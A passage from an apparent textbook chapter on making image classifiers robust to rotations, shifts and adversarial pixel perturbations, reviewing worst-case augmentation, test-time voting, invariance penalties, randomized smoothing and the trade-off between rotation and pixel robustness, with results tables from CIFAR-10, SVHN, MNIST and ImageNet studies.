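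Worst-of-10 training also did better than training with random draws when tested on random transformations, so its worst-case gain did not come from giving up average performance. It used much more computation, though, and the table doesn't show how well training with random draws would have done with the same amount.

The errors are spread unevenly over images. A random transformation causes the standard CIFAR-10 model to misclassify an image about 38% of the time. If every image were equally fragile, the model would classify fewer than 1% of them correctly under all ten of ten random transformations. It did so for 20%, so the model classifies some images correctly under most transformations and others under almost none.

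Rotations and shifts also reduce accuracy more when combined than when applied separately. The standard CIFAR-10 model was 24.7% accurate under the worst rotation alone, 66.2% under the worst shift alone, and 2.8% under the worst combination of the two. Testing them only separately will therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which the code has to fill. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black. To check whether the lost edges explained the errors, they first put a black border around each CIFAR-10 picture so that none of it fell outside the frame, and the standard model's grid accuracy was still only 6.6%. The choice of filling did affect accuracy, however. A model trained with black corners scored 60% on the grid with black corners and 41% with reflected pixels in the corners. Alternating between the two fillings in training gave 57%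 with black corners and 53% with reflected pixels. The filling is therefore part of the transformation set, and the engineer's written description of the pipeline should mention it.

### Why following the gradient fails

Engstrom and colleagues also used the gradient search that adversarial training applies to pixels to adjust each image's angle and two shifts over 200 steps. The standard CIFAR-10 model kept 62.7% accuracy, slightly more than under a single random transformation. Using the worst of ten random transformations for each image reduced accuracy to 20.1%.

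Gradient search fails because the loss has many small peaks. A photograph may be classified correctly at one angle, wrongly a few degrees further on, and correctly again after that. Suppose the loss has twelve peaks between −30 and 30 degrees, and only one is high enough to cause an error. A gradient search climbs the peak nearest its starting point, so if the peaks are equally wide, it finds that one about one time in twelve. The grid tests an angle every two degrees, so it tests at least one angle on every peak. On MNIST, the loss also had large flat regions, where the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction.

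Gradient search works well in adversarial training on pixels, where the local maxima of the loss tend to have similar heights, so it hardly matters which one the search finds. With only three parameters, the maxima differ a great deal, but grid search is feasible. In 2019, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml confirmed both findings about rotations. One of their CIFAR-10 models kept 89.9% accuracy under gradient search but 69.7% under grid search, so gradient search alone would have missed two thirds of the errors that grid search found.

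### Voting over transformed copies

Voting does not change the trained model. At test time, the program runs the model on several randomly transformed copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Engstrom and colleagues rotated the copies by up to 15 degrees and shifted them by up to 5% of the image's size.

Voting helps when the model is wrong on fewer than half of the copies near an image. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and the program takes eleven votes. If the model is wrong on 30% of the nearby copies, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. If it is wrong on 60% of them, voting makes things worse, because the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

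| Model | Clean, one answer | Clean, vote | Grid, one answer | Grid, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random draws, wider range | 88.8% | 92.5% | 61.7% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10, wider range | 91.0% | 93.4% | 71.2% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, random draws, wider range | 66.2% | 71.5% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10, test range | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

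Voting lowered the standard CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy by twelve points, because it replaced upright images with rotated ones that the model could not classify reliably. Models trained on rotations mostly gained accuracy from voting.

Engstrom and colleagues report a headline ImageNet result of 56%, against 34% for a network with additional data augmentation. Only the 56% includes voting. When both networks use voting, the figures are 56% and 47%, so worst-of-10 training accounts for a little over nine points of the gap.

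Voting also widens the range of rotations the model must handle. If someone submits a picture rotated by 30 degrees, the voting copies may be rotated by 45. This probably explains why a wider training range helped more with voting. On CIFAR-10 with random draws, the wider range added about 3 points without voting and about 7 with it. The label audit also has to cover 45 degrees, even if no user rotates a picture that far.

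### A penalty for changing the answer

The methods so far compare each output with the label. A program can also compare the outputs with each other. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( f(x') \,\|\, f(x) \right).$$

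Here $x'$ is a transformed copy of $x$, either random or the most damaging one that a search finds, and $f$ gives the model's probabilities for each class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, whether or not they favor the right class, and grows as they separate. With two classes, a model that gives "parrot" 90% on the original and 60% on the copy has a divergence of 0.31. A model that gives it 60% on both has a divergence of zero, although it is less accurate.

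Invariance is provably the right target under certain conditions. Suppose the images can be divided into separate sets, each containing the tilted versions of one picture, all with the same label. The worst-case loss on a set depends only on the model's worst output for that set. If the model gives the correct class 90%, 80% and 60% on three versions, the worst loss is 0.51. Giving 90% on all three lowers it to 0.11. Any model whose outputs vary within a set can therefore be improved by using the best of those outputs for every version, so the model with the lowest worst-case risk is invariant. Minimising the ordinary loss among invariant models then gives the same result as minimising the worst-case risk. This also means that robustness does not reduce accuracy on the original images.

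The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent every invariant function, and sets that do not overlap. Rotations of up to 30 degrees from each image's position do overlap, as the images at 0, 20 and 40 degrees showed earlier. Yang and colleagues avoid this by including in each set only images that actually occur. If people photograph an object at tilts of between −15 and 15 degrees, those photographs form one set. Because the program isn't given a photograph's tilt, it must rotate the photograph by up to 30 degrees either way to cover the whole set, and this can produce tilts as large as 45 degrees, which lie outside the set. The program therefore minimises only an upper bound on the loss in the theorem.

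Their experiments used the same range of rotations and shifts and the same grid. Many of the house numbers in SVHN are naturally tilted.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random draws | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random draws with penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
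| Worst of 10 with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training reduced the grid error on CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 22.5%, a relative reduction of 22%, compared with 24% on SVHN. The third row is more useful to someone with limited compute, because a penalty on one random copy did slightly better than worst-of-10 training without a penalty and needed far fewer passes through the model. With this penalty, increasing the search from ten copies to twenty improved the CIFAR-10 result by only 0.2 points.

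Clean accuracy rose on SVHN, as the theorem suggests it should, but fell by almost two points on CIFAR-10. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are evidently too few for its result to hold.

These figures slightly overstate robustness. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ using grid accuracy on the test set, although a wide range of weights beat training without a penalty. Testing on a finer grid of 7,500 combinations also lowered accuracy by one to three points on CIFAR-10.

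The experiments also included networks with symmetry built into the architecture. One was equivariant to shifts, reflections and quarter turns, which gives no guarantee for a turn of 20 degrees. Without rotated training images, its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid was only 16.9%. With them it reached 71.6%, slightly below an ordinary network trained with random draws and a penalty.

Gradient search was more useful in training than in testing. Training with five gradient steps and a penalty gave the highest grid accuracy, 78.9% on CIFAR-10. A search that misses some errors can still produce examples that improve the model, but a test has to find an error if one exists.

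### Averaging losses or averaging answers

If voting across augmented copies of an image helps at test time, it seems natural to train the model that way too, by averaging its outputs over the copies and comparing only the average with the label. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, compared this with the simpler method of computing a loss for each copy and averaging the losses.

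Averaging the outputs gave lower accuracy than averaging the losses. With 8 copies of each ImageNet photograph, averaging the losses gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for a single copy. Averaging the probabilities gave 76.6%, and averaging the logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) gave 69.6%. All four accuracies are for a single prediction per photograph, made on an unaltered central crop.

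Averaging the logits across augmented copies before computing the loss can hide an error on one of them. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the correct class gets a logit of 6 on one copy and −2 on another. The average logit is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13, so training has little left to correct. Yet on the second copy alone, the model gives the correct class a probability of only 12%, with a loss of 2.1. Averaging the two losses instead gives 1.06, so the model still has to improve on the second copy.

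Botev and colleagues then added a Kullback–Leibler penalty between the predictions for every pair of copies. Accuracy rose to between 80.1% and 80.4% for all three methods, which suggests that the weaker methods had done worse because their predictions for individual copies disagreed. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised the best method's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.9%. The penalty needs no further passes through the network if the batch already contains several copies of each image.

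This extends the 2019 result to a much larger data set and to crops, flips and colour changes, but only for average accuracy, because Botev and colleagues did not search for the worst transformation. They ran each ImageNet setting once. They found that averaging over transformed copies at test time still added about two points or more after training for invariance.

### When the augmentation misses the change that matters

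An invariance penalty tends to add less when the random augmentations already cover the changes in the test data. *DAIR* (Huang, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) penalises the squared difference between the square roots of the losses on an image and its augmented copy. In one experiment, the training digits were upright, their copies were rotated by random angles, and the test digits lay on their side. Augmentation alone scored 95.8%, and adding the penalty raised this to 95.95%.

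In another experiment, no test angle appeared in training. The original training digits were turned by 90 or 270 degrees, and the test digits were upright or upside down. The copies were at least 22.5 degrees from both the original and the test angles. The penalty raised accuracy from 71% to 84%, but the gain depended heavily on the penalty's weight. Validation accuracy was 74% at a tenth of the chosen weight and 71% at ten times the chosen weight, no better than with augmentation alone.

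The difference was largest on Colored MNIST. Huang and colleagues trained on digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% of the time, added copies in random colours, and tested on digits whose colour agreed with it only 10% of the time. Augmentation alone scored 30%, and adding the penalty raised this to 73%, close to the 75% maximum that the noisy labels allow. Half of the training loss came from the original digits, where colour still helped predict the label. A flexible network can use colour when it looks informative and shape otherwise. The penalty discourages this strategy because it makes the model's loss differ between an original and its recoloured copy.

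### A limit on disagreement

The right weight for a penalty is hard to guess. The alternative is to state how much disagreement is acceptable and let training find the weight. Invariance-constrained learning does this by limiting the loss on transformed inputs. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) instead limits the difference between the outputs for the original and transformed inputs.

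Their problem is domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several sources, such as hospitals, and must work at a new one. They assume that a function $G(x, e)$ converts an underlying image $x$ into the version that source $e$ would record, and that the label does not depend on the source. A model with $f(G(x, e)) = f(x)$ for every source has the same expected loss at all of them, so there is no worst source left to search for. The task becomes

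$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[ d\left( f(x), f(G(x, e)) \right) \right] \le \gamma \quad \text{for every source } e,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. In practice the program trains an image-to-image network to imitate $G$, generates a new version of each image, and adjusts the penalty weight after each batch, much as invariance-constrained learning does.

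Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reports the same research from 2021. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals, the method reached 94.8% accuracy at an unseen hospital, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training. The hospitals' images differed mainly in staining and brightness, which the generator reproduced well. The gain was only one percentage point on satellite images of land use.

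Colored MNIST can be used to compare the training methods themselves. The correlation between colour and label varies in strength across its three sources and reverses in the last one.

| Training with the learned transformations | Average over three test sources | Source with reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 48.3% | 22.5% |
| Fixed penalty | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| Constraint | 68.5% | 63.5% |

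The constraint's advantage over the fixed penalty comes entirely from the last source. On one of the other two, the fixed penalty did better, by 73.7% to 68.4%. Huang and colleagues reached 73% with reversed colours using a fixed weight, which makes it doubtful that a fixed weight is inherently weaker. But they tuned the weight using validation images on which scores closely matched the test scores, while Robey chose settings without using the test source. The two experiments also used different augmentations. A constraint is plausibly most valuable when the weight can't be tuned because there is no data from the conditions in which the model will be used.

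### What each method is worth

All of these experiments used image networks from 2022 or earlier, so the accuracies are useful for comparing methods but don't indicate what current models achieve. The compute required depends mainly on how many times the model runs.

| Method | Training cost | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | About the same as ordinary training | Unchanged |
| Penalty on one random copy | About double, since the model trains on two versions | Unchanged |
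| Worst of 10 | About six times | Unchanged |
| Worst of 10 with penalty | Slightly more than six times | Unchanged |
| Voting over ten copies | Unchanged | Ten times |
| Constraint | Similar to a penalty, plus a generator if the change has no formula | Unchanged |

Random draws are enough when occasional errors are tolerable and the inputs vary by chance, as with an app whose users hold their phones at slightly different angles. If errors at even a few angles matter, a penalty on a random copy is the best thing to add first, because it gained 15 points on the CIFAR-10 grid for about twice the computation. Consistency training applies the same idea to language models. Worst-of-10 training makes sense when someone may choose the input deliberately, or when random draws barely improve the worst case, as on ImageNet.

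Voting suits a model that an engineer can't retrain, provided the model already handles most transformed copies correctly. Worst-of-10 training adds nine forward passes for every image processed in training, while voting over ten copies adds nine for every answer. If training goes through 1.3 million photographs 90 times, voting adds fewer forward passes until the model has given 117 million answers.

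A more thorough search also makes a mistaken range more harmful to training. With the inverted 6s and 9s and a range of 91 degrees, only 2.2% of random draws land where the two digits overlap. With ten draws per image, 20% of images have at least one copy there, and those copies tend to have the highest loss because the same picture appears under both labels. Up to a fifth of the updates in worst-of-10 training can therefore come from pictures that have no right answer. An engineer who switches from random draws to a search should first repeat the label audit at the edge of the range.

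## Whether random augmentation protects against adversarial perturbations

A CIFAR-10 photograph can change in 3,072 independent directions, one for each colour value. Random noise spreads its change over all of them, whereas an attacker can concentrate the whole change in the direction that leads most directly to an error. A model can therefore classify 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph correctly and still misclassify a copy that an attacker has altered, even if it looks identical to the original.

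### How close the nearest error is

The geometry is simplest for a linear classifier, whose flat boundary separates "parrot" from "not a parrot". Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every colour value of a parrot image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $s$. A Gaussian number exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so if 1% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the boundary must be $2.33s$ from the original image.

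The noise as a whole is much longer than that. Measure its length by the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $n$ colour values the typical length is $s\sqrt{n}$, or about $55s$ for a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is thus about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the general formula for a flat boundary:

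$$\text{distance to the nearest error} = -s \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the error rate on noisy copies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and $s = 0.1$, typical noise has length 5.54 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. When the classifier gives every colour value the same weight, an attacker can cover that distance by changing each value by 0.0042, which is about one of the 255 steps in an image file, while the noise changes a typical value by about 25 steps.

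Lowering the error rate on noisy copies moves the boundary away slowly. Reducing the rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only about doubles the distance, from $2.33s$ to $4.75s$.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula may not hold for them. Ford and colleagues tested it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error by following the gradient. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. When they added noise with $s = 0.08$ and a typical length of about 31 to a photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong class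 counted, the search found an error at 0.024. Gradient searches can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be smaller.

For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $2.33s$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best case. This limit applies to the noisy copies, not the original photograph. With $s = 0.1$, a classifier that failed only on copies whose noise was longer than about 5.7 would also have a 1% error rate, but the original would be about 5.7 away from the nearest error. The connection between noise and adversarial perturbations is therefore an experimental finding for unaltered photographs. Ford and colleagues also found an exception, an MNIST network that adversarial training made resistant to small perturbations but no better on noise.

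### Training on noise

Judging by the formula, training on noisy images should push the nearest error farther away. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise did moderately improve robustness to adversarial perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. Adversarial training also reduced errors on noisy images.

Noise training has trouble getting the error rate low enough. A CIFAR-10 network trained with $s = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise. An ordinarily trained network scored 95% on clean test images.

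Training on noise also made networks less accurate under some other changes. Training an ImageNet network on noise of up to $s = 0.4$ raised its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under contrast changes. Adversarial training had a larger side effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the most severe contrast change fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. An engineer who adds noise to a training pipeline should therefore also test the network on transformations that the pipeline doesn't include.

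### Randomized smoothing

Noise augmentation can support a mathematical guarantee if the program also votes over noisy copies when it answers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. They define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

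$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left( f(x + \eta) = c \right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them.

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit $p$ for the true probability of the class. The method allows a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high.
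4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class and the certified radius $R = s \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, give no answer.

For $s = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or 0.58, so no change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.58 can alter the answer of $g$. The formula is exact for two classes. With more classes it may understate the radius, because it is derived by assuming that all the remaining votes go to a single other class.

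The proof asks how many votes an attacker can take away. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all the classifiers that give the right class to 99% of the original cloud, the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of correct votes after the move is

$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{s} \right).$$

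In the example, a change of length 0.25 can reduce the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of length 0.5 can reduce it to 63%. A change of length 0.58 can reduce it to one half, at which point the majority can switch. The guarantee holds however curved the network's boundary is, because a flat boundary is the worst case here, although it was only an approximation when we estimated the distance to an error.

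The guarantee applies only to the vote, so training a network on noise and then running it once per image provides no guarantee. The network may make an error very close to the original image, but the vote is still correct if such errors fill only a small part of the cloud. Training on noise is still needed, because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify most of the noisy copies and make the vote wrong.

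Larger noise increases the radius for a given share of votes, but it also hides more of the image, so the share falls. Doubling $s$ from 0.25 to 0.5 enlarges the radius in our example only if $p$ stays above 88%. If $p$ falls below one half, the image loses its certificate. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet test images with ResNet-50 as the base classifier.

| Certified radius | Best noise level $s$ | Correct without any perturbation | Correct and certified at this radius |
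|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 can change ten colour values by 80 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who changes all of them equally within a length of 0.5 can move each by only about a third of a step. A pixel perturbation bound of 8/255 allows changes of length up to 12 on the same photograph, far more than any radius in the table. Such certificates also offer little protection against rotations, since even a slight rotation can change a photograph by more than these radii.

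Certification also takes a lot of computation: 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower limit $p$ stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8s$, or 0.95 for $s = 0.25$. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of the photographs. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

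### Crops, flips and mixed images

Most augmentation pipelines don't add Gaussian noise or take a vote, but researchers have still reported that newer augmentation methods make networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) noted that the earlier experiments always combined the new methods with classical augmentations such as flips, and usually augmented a fixed share of the images. Either choice could have produced the reported benefit.

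The researchers tested five methods separately. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and Manifold MixUp blends the network's internal representations of them. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and CutOut blanks out a patch. The fifth method adds images from a diffusion model. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with each method, and on CIFAR-100 with all but the diffusion images. They varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%, with and without classical augmentation (rotations, colour changes and left–right flips).

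Used alone, MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix made the networks clearly easier to attack than no augmentation did, and the harm grew with the share of augmented images. CutOut did slight harm, and the generated images made little difference. Classical augmentation greatly reduced errors under attack, both alone and combined with the newer methods. This supports the suspicion that the flips and rotations had produced much of the earlier benefit.

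Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues attacked the networks using a gradient search, with changes limited to 1/255 per pixel, an eighth of the usual bound for CIFAR-10, or to a Euclidean length of 0.1. They chose these sizes to be just large enough to reveal differences between the networks. Even under these small attacks, the best CIFAR-10 networks misclassified roughly half of the test images. When the researchers replaced the search with random changes of a fixed size, the CIFAR-10 predictions changed in only about 1% of cases or fewer, as we would expect from the geometry.

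Almost none of the benefit remains at the usual bound of 8/255. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues used a ten-step gradient search with this bound to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained with random crops and flips. Its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 0.05%. The accuracy of a network also trained on random rotations through the full circle fell to 0.00%. Ten steps is a fairly modest search, so these figures, if anything, overstate the networks' robustness.

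### The claim for soft labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Power of Many* that diverse augmentations do give strong robustness when the training labels are "soft". A soft label might assign 90% to "parrot" and divide the remaining 10% among the other classes, which discourages the network from becoming extremely confident. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

| Augmentation | Clean | One-step attack | One-step attack, soft labels | Multi-step attack |
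|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 4.6% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| RandAugment | 92.6% | 6.4% | 43.5% | 3.7% |
| AutoAugment | 92.1% | 6.1% | 41.5% | 2.4% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 3.8% | 44.2% | 4.8% |

Soft labels seem to make an enormous difference, but the evidence probably comes from a weak attack. Wang and colleagues describe the soft-label results only as "robust" accuracy, but the matching results without soft labels are identical to those for the one-step attack that turned the panda into a "gibbon". If the gradient of the loss changes direction near the image, one step can miss errors that several steps would find. CutMix kept 23.4% accuracy after one step but only 4.9% after several, so accuracy with soft labels may also be much lower under a better search.

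The CIFAR-100 results also cast doubt on the strength of the attacks, because all eleven training methods in the comparison had higher accuracy under the multi-step attack than under the one-step attack. A working multi-step attack with the same bound should usually lower accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack, so either the two attacks used different bounds or the multi-step attack worked badly.

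Mixing methods such as MixUp blend labels as well as images. With hard labels instead of soft ones, MixUp's accuracy under the "robust" test fell from 21.1% to 3.9%. Much of its apparent protection therefore came from the soft labels, whether or not the test was a good measure of robustness.

Wang and colleagues report much better results with their own method, which reaches 48.8% accuracy under the multi-step attack and 92.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but its perturbations are learned rather than random. They first train a separate network to produce pixel changes of up to 0.03 (almost 8/255) that raise the loss of classifiers with freshly randomised weights. They then freeze this network and use it to alter the training images. This takes less computation than searching for a new perturbation at every step, but it still trains the classifier on changes designed to cause errors.

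A result that good should also be tested with attacks that do not use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe a network that looked robust only because its gradient had become useless to the attacker. They trained it on MNIST digits with three kinds of pixel perturbation, and it learned to ignore brightness below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, so brightening one slightly has no effect and the gradient is zero, although brightening it further can change the answer. Under attacks that do not use the gradient, the network's accuracy was only 52%.

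Ford and colleagues suggest also testing defences on images with Gaussian noise, which takes little computation. A defence that has moved the decision boundary farther away would normally make fewer errors on these images. They tested several published defences that had only disrupted the gradient, and none did better on the noisy images than an undefended network.

### Why shifts and pixel changes can conflict

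Small pixel changes and small shifts don't change an image's true label, so an engineer may want a classifier that is invariant to both. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one artificial task no classifier can be. The task has two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature predicts the label fairly reliably by itself, while many weak features are nearly random individually but reliable when summed.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 when the label is +1 and −0.02 when it is −1. Their sum averages 200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The strong feature averages 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time.

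If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04, the averages of the weak features for an image labelled +1 can fall from 0.02 to −0.02, and a classifier that uses their sum is then right only 2.3% of the time. A classifier that uses the strong feature loses little accuracy, because 0.04 is small compared with 1. A classifier therefore needs the strong feature to resist pixel changes.

A shift has the opposite effect. It leaves the sum of the weak features almost unchanged but moves the strong feature. A classifier that reads the strong feature from its usual position then gets a weak feature instead, whose sign predicts the label only slightly better than chance. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the strong feature can end up in any of 49 positions.

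A classifier could try to add up all 49 positions, so as to include the strong feature wherever it is. But the strong feature contributes only about 1 to that sum, and the random variation of the others is about 7. In general the variation grows as the square root of the number of positions $N$. For every classifier, the average of the two worst-case error rates is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - O\left( \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \right),$$

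where the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For large $N$ this is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

Photographs are far more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the theorem covers them. They also trained networks on real images from CIFAR-10, one with pixel changes of up to 4/255 and another with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Training with a thorough search over one kind of change clearly did not protect against the other. The network trained on pixel changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them, but only about 9% against the worst rotation and shift found by a search. The network trained on rotations and shifts kept about 83% accuracy against those and 0.0% against pixel changes.

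They then trained networks on both. For each image, they searched for the worst pixel change and the worst rotation and shift, then trained on whichever gave the higher loss. When the attacker could choose either kind for each test image, the CIFAR-10 network was right 65.7% of the time. Results from the two specialised networks suggest that 71.0% would be possible if there were no conflict, about 5 points higher. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.3, the joint network reached 83.8%, about 8 points below the possible 91.4%.

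These are among the better-tested figures on the subject. The researchers ran the gradient search for 100 steps from 20 starting points on each CIFAR-10 image, added attacks that ignore the gradient, and tried every rotation and shift on a grid. The joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they had enough capacity to fit both kinds of change. Accuracy dropped only on new images, where the networks may have been relying on memorised examples.

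### Widening the rotation range

Kamath and colleagues studied how the conflict depends on the range of rotations. They trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks, the first without rotations and the others with random rotations over increasingly wide ranges, up to 180 degrees either way. They then measured how many predictions on upright images stayed the same after a pixel attack.

As the range of training rotations widened, the networks became more consistent under rotation and less consistent under pixel changes. For the network trained on all angles, a pixel bound of 2/255 reduced the share of unchanged predictions by more than 50%. The network trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees did better. The same pattern appeared in networks with rotations built into their architecture and in networks trained on wider shifts. At 8/255 the effect can't be seen, because accuracy is close to zero with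 or without rotation training.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that rotations, flips and colour changes reduce errors under small attacks, but they compared classical augmentation with no augmentation. The networks of Kamath and colleagues already had crops and flips and differed only in their rotation range. Both findings could well hold, with a little augmentation helping and a very wide range doing harm. The two experiments used different networks and measures, so they can't show where augmentation starts to do harm.

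Kamath and colleagues also report the reverse effect. As they raised the pixel bound in adversarial training, fewer predictions stayed the same under rotation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The effect can be much smaller when measured by accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images rotated randomly through the full circle, the ordinary network was right 34.0% of the time and the adversarially trained one 33.1%, even though the adversarially trained network was almost 13 points less accurate on upright images. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, training on pixel changes slightly raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, from 5.9% to about 9%. The evidence that training on wide rotations weakens pixel robustness is therefore more convincing than the evidence for the reverse.

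The conclusion that a wider range of angles does more harm depends on the experiments, because the theory doesn't explain it. In a preprint version of the same paper, Kamath and colleagues derive a limit on accuracy under random rotations for a task much like the one with strong and weak features. Suppose the strong feature is right 70% of the time and a classifier's accuracy under pixel attack is also 70%. The formula then caps accuracy on upright images at 70% and allows 100% on all the others. The limit is 92.5% if the rotations are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and 85% if they are only 0 and 180. It is lower for the larger step only because half of the images are upright instead of a quarter.

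### A curriculum for both

Kamath and colleagues found that when they trained first for one kind of robustness and then for the other, the second stage erased what the first had achieved. They propose a curriculum that trains on both kinds of change together and gradually makes both harder. At each step, the program rotates an image by a random angle and then searches for a damaging pixel change to the rotated image. The best schedule they found starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees and pixel changes of up to 2/255. These limits rise to 150 degrees and 4/255 after 75 epochs (passes through the training data), when the program lowers the learning rate, and to 180 degrees and 8/255 after 90 epochs.

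| Training on CIFAR-10 | Pixel attack, 8/255 | Unaltered images | Random rotation, any angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotations | 0.0% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial training | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial training, then random rotations | 0.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Random rotations, then adversarial training | 45.8% | 81.0% | 33.2% |
| Both together at full strength | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
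| Both together, in three stages | 36.0% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| Random rotations first, then the three stages | 37.2% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

The curriculum did better on all three measures than training with rotations and pixel perturbations at full strength throughout. Most of the gain on unaltered and rotated images came from raising the pixel bound gradually. When the researchers raised the bound gradually but allowed all rotations from the start, the network scored 62.2% on unaltered images and 61.1% on rotated ones. When they gradually widened only the rotations and fixed the bound at 8/255, it scored 58.1% and 55.5%.

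Robustness to the pixel attack and robustness to rotation still conflicted. Even the best row is almost 8 points below adversarial training under the pixel attack, about 21 points below rotation training on rotated images, and more than 18 points below rotation training on unaltered images. A schedule with narrower early ranges, of 30 and then 60 degrees, kept 38.6% accuracy under the pixel attack but only 53.3% under rotation. A range of 180 degrees is extreme for photographs, and an application that needs only 15 degrees might lose much less.

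### Attacks that combine the changes

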